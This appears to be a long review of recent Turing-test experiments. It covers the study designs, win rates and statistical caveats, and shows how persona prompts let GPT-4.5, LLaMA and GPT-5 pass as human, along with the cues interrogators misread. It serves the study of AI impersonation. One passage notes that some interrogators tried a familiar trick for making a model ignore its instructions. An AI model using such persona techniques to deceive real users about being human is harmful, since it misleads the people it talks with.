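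About 35% of the reasons interrogators gave for their decisions concerned linguistic style, and 27% concerned social or emotional traits. Few concerned knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators accused witnesses of being too formal or too informal, too wordy or too brief, and of having grammar that was too good or unconvincingly bad. Jones and Bergen concluded that no single style would convince everyone. They also suggested that language models' replies are typical of people in general but lack the oddities of an individual.

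Interrogators often cited an informal tone when they judged a machine to be human. When the witness really was human, they rarely gave that reason and were more likely to mention a plausible life story. Dragon's slang therefore seems to have been closer to how interrogators expected people to write than to how the people they met wrote.

It is less clear whether knowing about language models helped. In the main analysis, interrogators who claimed to know more about them were more accurate. When the researchers repeated the analysis with d′, no interrogator characteristic had a significant effect, and knowledge made no difference in the follow-up study either.

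### The controlled follow-up

The public test had drawn volunteers from social media, some of whom had played many games or pretended to be machines. For the follow-up in 2024, Jones and Bergen published their hypotheses in advance and recruited paid participants through the research platform Prolific, each of whom played once. About 100 participants were human witnesses. The researchers randomly assigned the other 402 to question a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA for up to five minutes. Both language models used an updated version of the Dragon prompt.

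Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. The interval for GPT-4 was 44% to 63%. GPT-4 passed under the rule the researchers had set beforehand, which required that interrogators do no better than chance against it but still be able to detect ELIZA.

GPT-3.5's result was surprising because the same model had scored only 14% with the Dragon prompt in 28 games of the public test. Several things changed between the two tests, including the participants and details of the prompt. The jump is another reason not to treat any of these scores as a fixed property of a model.

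Interrogators who judged GPT-4 to be human were 73% confident on average, so they didn't think they were guessing. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, and more confident verdicts about human witnesses tended to be less accurate. Small talk was the most common approach, used by 36% of interrogators, while only 13% tested knowledge or reasoning. Accuracy averaged 78% in games with questions about logic or maths and 75% in games with questions about human experiences, compared with about 60% overall. Games against ELIZA may have raised those averages, and skilled interrogators may have preferred such questions, but the figures still suggest that GPT-4 had weaknesses that small talk did not expose. Being able to ask questions probably helped, since judges who only read transcripts did worse (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2025, *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*).

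### Reading the 54%

Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time, a difference of 13 points. GPT-4's rate should be compared with that 67%, not with 50%. With equal numbers of each, interrogators would have been right 56.5% of the time, so their discrimination was weak but not zero (d′ of about 0.34).

Jones and Bergen report a statistically significant difference between GPT-4 and people (p = 0.017). A direct calculation from the published rates is more borderline, with a 95% interval from about zero to 27 percentage points. The follow-up alone is modest evidence that interrogators could tell GPT-4 from people, but it is more convincing alongside the public test, which had many more games and showed a similar gap among first-time interrogators.

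The study's design also affected how inclined people were to answer "human". The instructions said that the witness would be either a human or an AI, but three-quarters of the interrogators met a machine. They answered "human" 48% of the time, as if they expected equal numbers of each. They would probably have been more suspicious if they had known the true proportion. If everyone's threshold for saying "machine" had fallen by half a standard deviation, GPT-4's score would have dropped from 54% to about 34%, and the human score from 67% to about 48%. GPT-4 would then have failed by the 50% standard, even though its replies and the interrogators' ability to detect it had not changed.

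Jones and Bergen attribute the human score of only two-thirds to what interrogators now expect of machines. A fluent reply is good evidence of a person when chatbots are poor, but it becomes weaker evidence as people come to expect fluent machines, so they mistake more real people for machines. The human score can therefore change from year to year and between groups of interrogators, and each study needs to measure its own.

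Some researchers still use the 50% standard. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners heard recorded dialogues and decided whether one of the speakers was a person or a speech system. The paper cites Jones and Bergen for the idea that a score above 50% suggests listeners cannot tell the difference, but machines can score above 50% even when listeners detect some of them. For example, a listener who labels 40% of the machines and none of the people as machines gives the machines a score of 60%.

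#### Where the 77% comes from

In their 2026 paper on three-party tests, Jones and Bergen write that interrogators in the follow-up judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and GPT-4o, a later model, 77% of the time. The 77% comes from an expanded version of the study, which Jones and Bergen published in June 2025 with Ishika Rathi and Sydney Taylor. For that version, they repeated the experiment with undergraduates and gave GPT-4o the same persona prompt. The students judged real people to be human 71% of the time.

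GPT-4o's 77% is a much stronger result than GPT-4's 54%, because GPT-4o did slightly better than the people in the same experiment. The students called GPT-4o a machine 23% of the time and called people machines 29% of the time, so they showed no sign of being able to pick out the machine. But the rise from 54% to 77% does not measure progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, because the interrogators had also changed.

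Comparing a machine's score with the human score corrects for interrogators' bias towards one answer, but not for mistaken ideas of what people are like. An interrogator who expects people to write in slang may accept a machine that uses slang and reject a person who writes carefully. A second witness, as in three-party tests, might make the interrogator reconsider, but GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt later won most of its games in that format.

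## The three-party experiments with GPT-4.5, LLaMA and GPT-5

In three experiments, Jones and Bergen gave interrogators a second witness, so that they could compare the machine with a real person. Interrogators still failed to pick out the person reliably when the machine had a well-chosen persona prompt. The first two experiments appeared as a preprint in March 2025. *PNAS* published the full paper in May 2026, with a third experiment in which the games lasted three times as long.

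### The five-minute games

The first experiment used 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who had an average age of 21 and took part for course credit. The second repeated it with 158 paid participants from Prolific, whose average age was 39.

Each participant played eight rounds in random order, four as an interrogator and four as a human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine, and sent the first message in both. Messages could contain up to 300 characters, and nobody could send two in a row. The software delayed the machine's replies according to message length. After five minutes, or earlier if they felt ready, interrogators chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. They never learned whether they had been right. The researchers analysed 1,023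 games with a median length of 4.2 minutes. A typical conversation contained eight messages.

The main machine witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B. Each played with two prompts. In the minimal prompt, the researchers told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it recent news, the instructions that human participants received, and facts those participants would know, such as what the Prolific study paid or which psychology courses the university was offering. The persona prompt added a character, a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. GPT-4o, with only the minimal prompt, and ELIZA served as weaker witnesses.

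Every interrogator was due to meet each of the two persona versions once, one of the two models with the minimal prompt, and either GPT-4o or ELIZA. The persona versions therefore played about twice as many games as the others. These were the machines' win rates:

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) | 73% |
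| LLaMA, persona prompt | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) | 56% |
| LLaMA, minimal prompt | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) | 21% |

The last column gives the published totals. Totals calculated from the counts differ from these by about half a point for GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt and for GPT-4o.

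Jones and Bergen used the same rule for passing as in their 2024 follow-up, and both persona versions met it in both groups. They also tested whether any machine did significantly better than 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt did so in both groups, but LLaMA only on Prolific.

The students identified the human more accurately than the Prolific participants did, whichever machine was the other witness. With LLaMA and the persona prompt, the gap was 19 points (95% interval about 7 to 32). Jones and Bergen suggest that students could use what they had in common with the human witness, for example by asking about the latest slang or where to eat lunch on campus. Students also asked more questions about logic and maths, while Prolific participants asked more about emotions and more often invited the witness to say something taboo. But the students were more accurate with almost every kind of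 question, so their choice of questions explains little of the difference.

The human witnesses may also have contributed, although the experiments didn't test this. Among students, the 19-year-old persona competed with people of about the same age, who may have written similarly. On Prolific, it usually competed with someone much older, and its slang may have seemed more obviously human than an older adult's polite replies.

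### How much detection a pass can hide

LLaMA's persona version passed among the students, who gave 59 correct verdicts out of 108, but their underlying accuracy against it could have been as high as 64%. An experiment of this size often misses a modest ability to detect the machine. The students would have needed about 63 correct verdicts to do significantly better than chance. With an underlying accuracy of 55%, they would have reached that number in only about one such experiment in four, and even with 60% they would have fallen short about a third of the time. Jones and Bergen write that a machine with a 50% win rate in a three-party test is indistinguishable from a person, but there were too few student games to show that LLaMA is.

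The results for the models with the minimal prompt show the same weakness. On Prolific, neither model's win rate was significantly below 50%, so both met that part of the rule for passing. But interrogators picked the human over GPT-4.5 in 44 of 76 games (58%), and their underlying accuracy could have been as high as 68%. The students were right 72% of the time, which shows that people could detect the difference.

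LLaMA's other result is stronger. Prolific interrogators picked the human over its persona version only 35% of the time, with an interval of 28% to 43%. The whole interval is below 50%, which rules out an undetected ability to pick the right witness. Why they were wrong so often is a separate question, which also applies to GPT-4.5.

### The fifteen-minute replication

Five minutes may be too short to expose a machine. Marcus objected in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that a system that fools many people briefly might not fool a trained judge for hours. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* also criticises the small number of messages.

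Jones and Bergen responded with the third experiment, in which 205 people recruited on Prolific completed 396 games. Interrogators had fifteen minutes and could not stop early, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the researchers used its newer model GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games (89 of 150), LLaMA won 56% (84 of 151) and ELIZA won 17% (16 of 95).

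Both language models passed again. The LLaMA result is more informative than the one from the student experiment because the interval for interrogator accuracy is about 37% to 52%, so interrogators like these could have had at most a very slight ability to pick the human. GPT-5's win rate was only just significantly above 50% after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

The replication answers the objection that interrogators only needed a few more minutes, but it doesn't establish that time makes no difference. Among Prolific participants, LLaMA's win rate was 65% in the short games and 56% in the long ones, while ELIZA's was 27% and 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, but the combined drop of about 10 points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 18, is harder to attribute to chance. However, the researchers recruited the two groups at different times, so the interrogators may have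 differed in other ways. GPT-5's result doesn't show whether time matters, because there is no five-minute result for the same model.

Comparisons of game length within each experiment are also mixed. In the five-minute studies, interrogators were more accurate in longer games against LLaMA but less accurate in longer games against ELIZA. They could end those games when they liked, so some games may have run longer because they were still unsure. In the fifteen-minute games, the number of messages had no significant effect on accuracy. Jones and Bergen accept that tests of an hour or more might be more demanding.

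### What the persona prompt changed

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and LLaMA's from 38% to 56%. The minimal prompt told the models their goal but not how a convincing person might behave. Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, said that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. He attributed their success to making mistakes as a person would, not to displaying knowledge.

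Marcus saw the need for coaching as evidence that the models relied on tricks. He compared the slangy introvert with Eugene Goostman's 13-year-old boy, and pointed out that ELIZA had beaten ChatGPT when ChatGPT had no persona. The results only partly support him. ELIZA's 23% and GPT-4o's 21% are effectively a tie, and the two were never matched against each other. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt won 36% of its games. Its lead over ELIZA was not significant in either group alone, but was about 12 points when the groups were combined, with an interval of roughly 1 to 23 points. That is still a small advantage for a modern language model over a program from the 1960s.

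Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions. People wrote ELIZA's rules too, and a language model with no prompt might fail simply by identifying itself as an AI. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into a model, removing the need for the prompt. This is a good answer to the claim that the pass doesn't count, because an interrogator is talking to the whole system, including its instructions.

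But the researchers had chosen those instructions after an exploratory study, in which they tried five prompts and seven language models and kept the prompt and the two models that did best. The win rates come from new games, so this selection doesn't inflate them, but they show how well a carefully chosen combination can perform. A model that someone sets up casually may be much easier to detect. The students picked the human over GPT-4.5 72% of the time with the minimal prompt and only 31% with the persona prompt. Changing a human model's instructions can therefore remove the signs that would have made readers suspicious, without making the model any better at predicting what people do.

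#### Whether style is enough

Jones and Bergen accept that style contributed to the result, since interrogators often mentioned it. But they argue that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, because in a three-party test the machine has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with. This argument doesn't quite work, because an interrogator who thinks slang is a sign of a person could choose the machine over the human witness just because it uses more slang.

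The difference between the two models is a better reason to think that more than the persona mattered. With the same persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and LLaMA won 56%. Among students, the gap was 24 points. GPT-4.5 must have played the part more convincingly, though the win rates don't show how.

Because the models played an invented character, they also had no real person's life to get wrong. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of individual people, points out that a successful fictional persona is not a copy of anyone. If GPT-4.5 claimed to be studying biology, no real student's life could contradict it. An imaginary 19-year-old only has to be plausible and consistent, whereas a model of the nurse Maria could also be wrong about her sister's wedding.

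### What interrogators asked and noticed

The models also benefited from the questions that interrogators chose. In 61% of games, interrogators made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details. In 50%, they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19% of games, and in 13% they tested whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the game. Only 12% of games included the questions about knowledge and reasoning that Turing had imagined. (A game could fall into several of these categories.)

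Interrogators were most accurate in games where they said something bizarre or tried a familiar way of making a language model ignore its instructions, though few did either. Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these approaches helped by taking the model outside ordinary conversation, or whether skilled interrogators happened to prefer them. An experimenter would have to assign questions to interrogators at random to find out.

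Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. In the 2024 follow-up, games with questions about human experiences had above-average accuracy, but the studies used different models and formats, so the difference doesn't prove that such questions have stopped working. Jones and Bergen plausibly suggest that these questions might be easy for a language model because its training text contains many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, which it can draw on without having experienced either.

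When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%) or how the conversation had gone (23%), for example that one witness kept avoiding questions. Many cited only a gut feeling. Verdicts tended to be most accurate when interrogators based them on how directly a witness handled questions or on something it didn't know. One interrogator judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something that any AI should know. This reasoning can be sound for language models, but it would work poorly for a person with unusual expertise, such as the Shakespeare enthusiast whom some judges mistook for a computer at the 1991 Loebner contest.

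#### Ordinary interrogators and experts

No characteristic of the interrogators consistently predicted their accuracy. People who reported knowing more about language models, or using chatbots more often, were not significantly more accurate in either the student group or the Prolific group. The fifteen-minute experiment gave the same result. Some other characteristics mattered in only one group. For instance, the students had some idea of how accurate they had been, but the Prolific participants did not.

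This is limited evidence about expertise. The participants rated their own knowledge, and each played at most four games as interrogator. A student who has read about language models is also different from someone who tests them for a living. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's contrast between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". An ordinary person chatting with a machine may accept it as intelligent, while an expert may design questions to test abilities the machine lacks. Most of these games were closer to friendly conversation.

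However, an expert's question would identify the machine only if people answered it differently. If most human witnesses would also fail a difficult reasoning problem, the machine's failure is no reason to pick the other witness as the human. Rapaport describes the expert as implicitly comparing the machine with an ideally intelligent person, but the interrogator in a three-party test has to compare it with whoever is in the other chat.

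*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* also objects that interrogators received no bonus for a correct verdict and took no quiz to check that they understood the task. It adds that switching between questioning and answering might have confused them, and that what they saw in one round might have misled them in the next. The last objection is weakened by the fact that participants received no feedback that could have taught them the wrong lesson. The paper also treats the failure of about a quarter of interrogators to identify ELIZA as a sign of a poor test, but some of them chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

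Jones and Bergen reply that Turing didn't specify who the interrogators should be or what incentives they should have, and that they used lay interrogators in keeping with what most people regard as the standard version of the test. They agree that interrogators might do better if they were rewarded, practised with feedback, or were experts in AI or psychology, and they propose testing all of these.

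Lay interrogators are the right choice for testing whether ordinary people notice a model's errors. The missing bonus also matters less than it would in a test of how well anyone could do. Someone who reads a human model's output at work may have no reward for spotting a strange reply and may never have considered that it could be false, whereas the interrogators knew that one of their two witnesses was a machine.

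### "More human than human"

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human in 185 of its 254 games. Boredom or confusion among the interrogators can't explain this result, because guessing would not favour the machine. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* nevertheless treats interrogator accuracy below 50% as proof that an experiment has gone wrong.

#### Reversing the verdicts

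The students, who played first, mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in 74 of 107 games. The later Prolific interrogators made the same mistake in 111 of 147 games, or 76%. A rule that reversed each interrogator's choice, based on the students' results, would therefore have been a fairly good detector of GPT-4.5 in the Prolific games. Those games are a fairer test of the rule than the students' games, from which it was derived.

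Reversing every verdict works only for an interrogator who knows which machine is playing. Against ELIZA on Prolific, it would be right 27% of the time. Across all six machines, which won 479 of the 1,023 games, it would be right 47% of the time, slightly less often than the original verdicts, which were right 53% of the time.

The reversal shows that a difference between human and machine affected interrogators' choices, but that they drew the wrong conclusion from it. PARRY's readers had made a similar mistake when they attributed its disordered thinking to a patient. With GPT-4.5, interrogators mislabelled human and machine so often that their accuracy fell well below chance.

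#### A measured case of mislabelling

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to study such mistakes by separating *encoding*, the information in a text about who or what produced it, from *readout*, how a judge uses that information. A judge may fail because the text lacks the information, or because the judge ignores or misreads it.

In the experiments, each judge read a short story about a social situation and two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Half the judges had to pick the human answer, and the other half the AI answer. More than 3,800 people each judged one pair. The researchers also used GPT-4 and GPT-5 as judges. To measure encoding, they trained a simple statistical model on features such as length, typing errors and punctuation. This model distinguished human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and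 from GPT-5's with about 93%, so the texts contained plenty of information about their source.

GPT-4 misread that information when it acted as a judge. Its own answers were typically longer than people's, and it tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to pick the AI's or the human's. It was therefore usually right when picking the AI answer, but wrong more often than right when picking the human one. Its d′ on the second task was −1.11, where 0 would mean guessing, so it was detecting a real difference but attributing it to the wrong source.

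Human judges did better than chance in these experiments, but they had trouble adjusting to GPT-5. Unlike its predecessors, GPT-5 did not reliably give longer answers than people, yet the judges still gave considerable weight to length. They made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which had become better clues. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judges were relying on rules of thumb that had suited earlier models.

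People also did worse when asked to pick the human answer than when asked to pick GPT-5's (d′ of 0.27 against 0.77), even though there was one of each, so picking either answer also identified the other. Jones and Bergen asked interrogators to pick the human, so some might have done better if asked to pick the machine. This comparison between the studies is only suggestive, because Zhao and colleagues used written answers, not conversations, and had not told GPT to imitate a person. Their results show that a judge can notice a real difference between human and machine but attribute it to the wrong one. They don't show which cue misled the interrogators who met GPT-4.5.

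#### Matching what people expect

Jones and Bergen explain the 73% by interrogators' expectations. Interrogators compare a witness with their mental pictures of how people and AI behave, because they can't check the witness against humanity as a whole. A machine can therefore beat a real person by fitting the picture of people better or the picture of AI worse.

This explanation fits the persona results, since the prompt made the models less like the formal, knowledgeable assistant that many people associate with AI. It also complicates the finding that knowledge about language models made no difference. An interrogator who is very sensitive to style but believes that slang means a human will usually be wrong about a machine that uses slang, while one who notices nothing and guesses will be right half the time. Accuracy depends on both what interrogators perceive and what they believe about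 it, so two people with the same score may differ in both.

#### Human witnesses without a role

GPT-4.5 was also instructed to act as an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, while the human witnesses appeared as themselves. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people given the same instructions might have matched GPT-4.5. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how good the imitation was.

The experiments never compared GPT-4.5 with the kind of person it was pretending to be, so they can't show whether its 73% win rate was too low or too high for an accurate imitation. If real, introverted 19-year-olds who use slang would beat the other human witnesses in 80% of games, GPT-4.5 would be slightly less convincing than they are. If they would win only 60%, it would be exaggerating whatever makes them convincing. In either case, the imitation would be inaccurate.

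The human witnesses' motivation may matter too. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* recommends paying a bonus to both the interrogator and the human witness when the interrogator is right. In the experiments with GPT-4.5, witnesses were asked to convince the interrogator that they were human, but they earned nothing extra for succeeding. A witness who typed short, indifferent replies would have made the machine seem more human by comparison, which could push interrogator accuracy below 50%.

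Experimenters could separate the quality of the imitation from the appeal of the character by giving both witnesses the same character and the same reason to play it well. Jones and Bergen note that some passages in Turing's paper suggest a game of this kind, in which a man and a machine both pretend to be a woman. They add that this game would probably be harder for the interrogator.

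## Three-party and group tests under other rules and in other languages

In the experiments with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, interrogators usually failed to pick out the person. In two other three-party tests, both from 2025, interrogators identified a version of GPT-4 at least 90% of the time. Restrepo Echavarría ran the smaller test, and Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) ran the larger one, reported in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (first released as *The Imitation Game According to Turing*). Other researchers have tried a newer model in Finnish, group chats and spoken conversation. Together, these tests help to show how much a pass depends on the model, its instructions and the conditions of the game.

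### Two tests that GPT-4 failed

Restrepo Echavarría ran ten seven-minute tests of ChatGPT-4 with different interrogators and human witnesses. The interrogators correctly identified the machine in nine. They said they recognised it because its answers were more intelligent than the person's. Prompts such as Dragon help to hide this difference.

According to Temtsin and colleagues, Restrepo Echavarría concluded that ChatGPT-4 had a 0.98% probability of passing. That figure is the chance that interrogators guessing at random would get exactly nine of ten verdicts right (10/1,024), and their chance of getting at least nine right is 1.07%. Neither figure is the probability that the machine would pass another test. The 95% interval for interrogator accuracy runs from about 60% to 98%. The interrogators were almost certainly not guessing, but ten games are too few to show whether the machine was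 slightly or extremely easy to detect.

*ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (Giunti, 2025) disputes the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails and Restrepo Echavarría's claim that nobody had yet run a minimally serious test. The second objection is reasonable, since Jones and Bergen had already run thousands of two-party games. Temtsin and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the interrogators held their two conversations at once or one after the other.

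Temtsin's group ran their own test at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The interrogator sat in one room with two laptops, one for questioning GPT-4-Turbo and the other for questioning a human witness in another room. Everyone practised with a simple chatbot first, and nobody played more than once. The interrogators could take as long as they liked. Turing said in 1952 that interrogators should not be experts on machines, so the researchers excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments.

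Interrogators identified the machine in 36 of 37 games (97%, with an interval of 88% to 100%). Under the rough bound for judges who compare a pair, even 88% accuracy, the low end of that interval, requires a total variation distance of about 0.5 between the machine's conversations and people's. The difference was therefore large, and people with no special knowledge could see it.

The researchers also ran 37 games in which a man tried to pass as a woman. Interrogators were right in 16 of them (43%), so GPT-4-Turbo also failed Turing's 1950 comparison with the man by a wide margin. This result also suggests that the interrogators were not simply good at seeing through any pretence. They found the man harder to judge and typically spent 24 minutes on his games, compared with 12 on the machine's. *Who are you?* (2026) also uses human impersonators for comparison, in games where a machine imitates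 one particular person.

### Why the results differ

The tests that GPT-4 failed differ in several ways from the ones that later models passed. Some of the results from Jones and Bergen help to separate these differences:

| Machine and prompt | Interrogators | Time | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, formal student | New Zealand university | No limit (median 12 min) | 36 of 37 (97%) |
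| ChatGPT-4 | Restrepo Echavarría's participants | 7 min | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | US undergraduates | 5 min | 45 of 54 (83%) |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | US undergraduates | 5 min | 47 of 65 (72%) |
| GPT-4.5, slangy persona | US undergraduates | 5 min | 33 of 107 (31%) |
| GPT-5, slangy persona | Prolific | 15 min | 61 of 150 (41%) |

The closest comparison with the New Zealand result is GPT-4o with the minimal prompt, because GPT-4o belongs to the same family as GPT-4-Turbo and had no carefully chosen character. Students detected it 83% of the time in five minutes, 14 points below the New Zealand figure (interval from about zero to 26 points). Most of the gap between 97% and the 31% for GPT-4.5 therefore appears without any change in the rules.

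The prompt alone can have a very large effect, as the two GPT-4.5 rows show. Temtsin's group told their model to be a student at the university who knew only English, and to answer in no more than two sentences of formal language with frequent grammatical errors. Formal language with frequent errors is an odd combination, and interrogators in other tests often took formality as a sign of AI. The group also told the model to wait before answering, as a person would. A language model can't slow down its own output, so unless the software added a delay, the replies may have arrived faster than anyone could type.

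The model also matters, although its effect is harder to isolate. In the written-answer experiments by Zhao and colleagues, people were better at telling GPT-4's answers from human ones than GPT-5's. When they picked the model's answer, their d′ was 1.36 with GPT-4 and 0.77 with GPT-5. When they picked the human answer, it was 1.10 and 0.27. This supports the idea that newer models are harder to detect even when they aren't given a character to play.

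Temtsin's group suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes. But GPT-5 and LLaMA passed in the fifteen-minute replication, while the New Zealand interrogators typically needed only twelve minutes to identify GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. The few who decided within five minutes were all correct. The researchers found no significant effect of duration on accuracy, but they could hardly have detected one in the games with the machine, which produced only one wrong verdict. As in the five-minute studies, the long games may also have been the difficult ones.

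Other possible explanations have not been separated from one another. The New Zealand interrogators had practised, and they played under supervision instead of at home. The human witnesses may have made more effort than people online, which would have helped interrogators recognise them. Testing GPT-5 with the slangy persona under the New Zealand rules would show how much these conditions matter. Temtsin and colleagues think their result might extend to other language models because, in their view, progress has become incremental. GPT-5's 59% win rate makes this doubtful, at least for a model with a good persona prompt.

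### A newer model in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finland in May 2026. They expected interrogators to recognise the model by its language, because language models learn from much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In an earlier imitation game, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country had found it hard to pass as majority Finns. The preregistered prediction was therefore that interrogators would detect the model more often than chance.

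Thirty-six people completed the experiment online, each acting as interrogator and witness at the same time. The interrogator typed a question and saw two answers together, one from a person and one from the model. They then chose which they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. After at least three rounds, they gave a final verdict on the whole conversation. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but half the interrogators asked five questions or fewer. With so little questioning, even these long games don't settle the objection that a persistent interrogator might expose a model over several hours.

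To reduce their own influence on the imitation, the researchers asked the model to write its persona prompt. It described an ordinary Finn aged 18 to 35 who wrote casually, forgot details and sometimes dodged questions. The researchers added only that each answer should be about as long as the human witness's. This removed a clue that might have given the machine away, and Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that it may have helped the model. In ordinary use, a model imitating a person would have no real answer whose length it could match.

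#### The identification ratio

Segersven and Henttonen report their results as an *identification ratio*:

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided).

The ratio is 1 if every verdict is right, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and 0 if right and wrong verdicts balance. The researchers counted a verdict as undecided if the interrogator gave it the lowest confidence rating. Of the final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided, so the ratio was 1/36, or 0.03. Of the *sequential verdicts*, which interrogators gave after each question, 66 were correct, 70 were incorrect and 42 were undecided, so the ratio was −0.02. Neither ratio differed significantly from zero, and the model passed under the rule the researchers had set in advance.

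Undecided verdicts pull this ratio towards zero. If interrogators gave 12 correct verdicts, 4 incorrect and 20 undecided, the ratio would be only 0.22, even though 75% of the definite verdicts were correct. Only three final verdicts in Finland were undecided, so they made little difference.

The small number of games is a more serious problem. Excluding undecided verdicts, interrogators were right 17 times out of 33, or 51.5%. A method suited to small samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 67%, so the interrogators may have had no ability to pick out the person, or they may have been able to do so two times out of three.

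The interrogators would have needed about 23 correct verdicts out of 33 to do significantly better than chance. If their underlying accuracy had been 60%, they would have reached that number in only about one such experiment in six. The sequential verdicts narrow the range of plausible accuracies somewhat. The average interrogator's ratio was −0.03, with an interval of about −0.21 to 0.15. A ratio of 0.15 would mean that roughly 60% of definite verdicts were right. The experiment had no manipulation check either.

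#### Why colloquial Finnish misled people

The reasons that interrogators gave are more revealing than the overall score. Segersven and Henttonen sorted the 178 sequential verdicts by their main basis:

| Basis of the verdict | Verdicts | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Known abilities, limits or habits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
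| Access to the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |
| Linguistic style | 58 | −0.35 |

Interrogators who judged by style were wrong significantly more often than right. Looking for signs of a personal life helped a little, and using knowledge of language models probably helped, although that result was not quite statistically significant. The categories are somewhat uncertain because the two researchers initially classified 39% of the verdicts differently. As in the English tests, skilled interrogators may have preferred the more successful approaches.

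The most misleading clue was colloquial Finnish. Interrogators cited it in 23 verdicts, always as evidence of a person. Of those verdicts, 2 were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. In one round, the interrogator asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness, writing in casual Finnish with a missing comma, advised worrying less about other people's opinions. The other advised starting to exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The interrogator chose the first as the human because of the writing style.

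Without those 23 verdicts, interrogators were right 64 times and wrong 55 times, so 54% of their remaining definite verdicts were correct. This comparison is rough because it removes verdicts after the results are known. But it shows that one mistaken belief about what AI can write was enough to cancel a small advantage from other clues. The GPT-4.5 results had suggested this kind of mislabelling, but here the misleading clue is known.

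In earlier imitation games, style was a good clue because human impostors often used the local language slightly wrongly. An outsider who can write convincing colloquial Finnish has probably spent years among Finns and is likely to know a lot about their lives. A language model can learn the style from text without living among the people who use it. Segersven and Henttonen describe a related case from 2025, in which a model in a Turing test among rock climbers used climbing slang and knew the facts, but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

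Interrogators who looked for signs of a personal life at least once were less confident in their final verdicts, even though this approach worked better than judging by style.

The Finnish result is evidence against the prediction that a less common language would make the machine obvious. It doesn't show that language has no effect, because the researchers didn't test the same model with the same procedure in English, where interrogators might have done even worse or slightly better.

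### Conversations among several people and machines

A group conversation changes the task, because a participant who says little can avoid attention and one who says a lot can crowd out everyone else. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language-model agents in online rooms of four. The agents used four fairly small open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Members of each room talked for three minutes about anything they liked, without knowing how many of them were people. Each member, human or machine, then had to name all the humans.

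Half of the participants that people identified as human were machines, and people failed to identify about a third of the real humans. Their overall accuracy was 72%, compared with 47% for the agents on the same task.

The 72% is hard to interpret because it is unclear how answers were scored. Di Maio and colleagues state that an answer counted as correct only if it named every human and nobody else, so random guessing would be right one time in eight. But they also give a separate accuracy for each of the four models, which suggests that they scored each participant individually. If so, a judge could have done at least as well by calling everyone a machine.

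Suppose judges assess 28 people and 72 machines, and they name 18 of the people and 18 of the machines as human. They are right about 18 people and 54 machines, or 72 out of 100. Someone who called all 100 participants machines would also be right 72 times. These numbers closely reproduce the published results. The judges can still tell people from machines to some extent, since they name 64% of the people as human but only 25% of the machines. Accuracy doesn't reflect this ability because machines far outnumber people.

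People wrote about five words per message, and the machines' messages were more than three times as long on average. Each machine also sent about three and a half times as many messages as each person, and people made about twice as many spelling mistakes. Despite these clear differences, people often picked a machine as human, possibly because they saw so little human writing. Machines produced most of the messages, and everyone had only three minutes.

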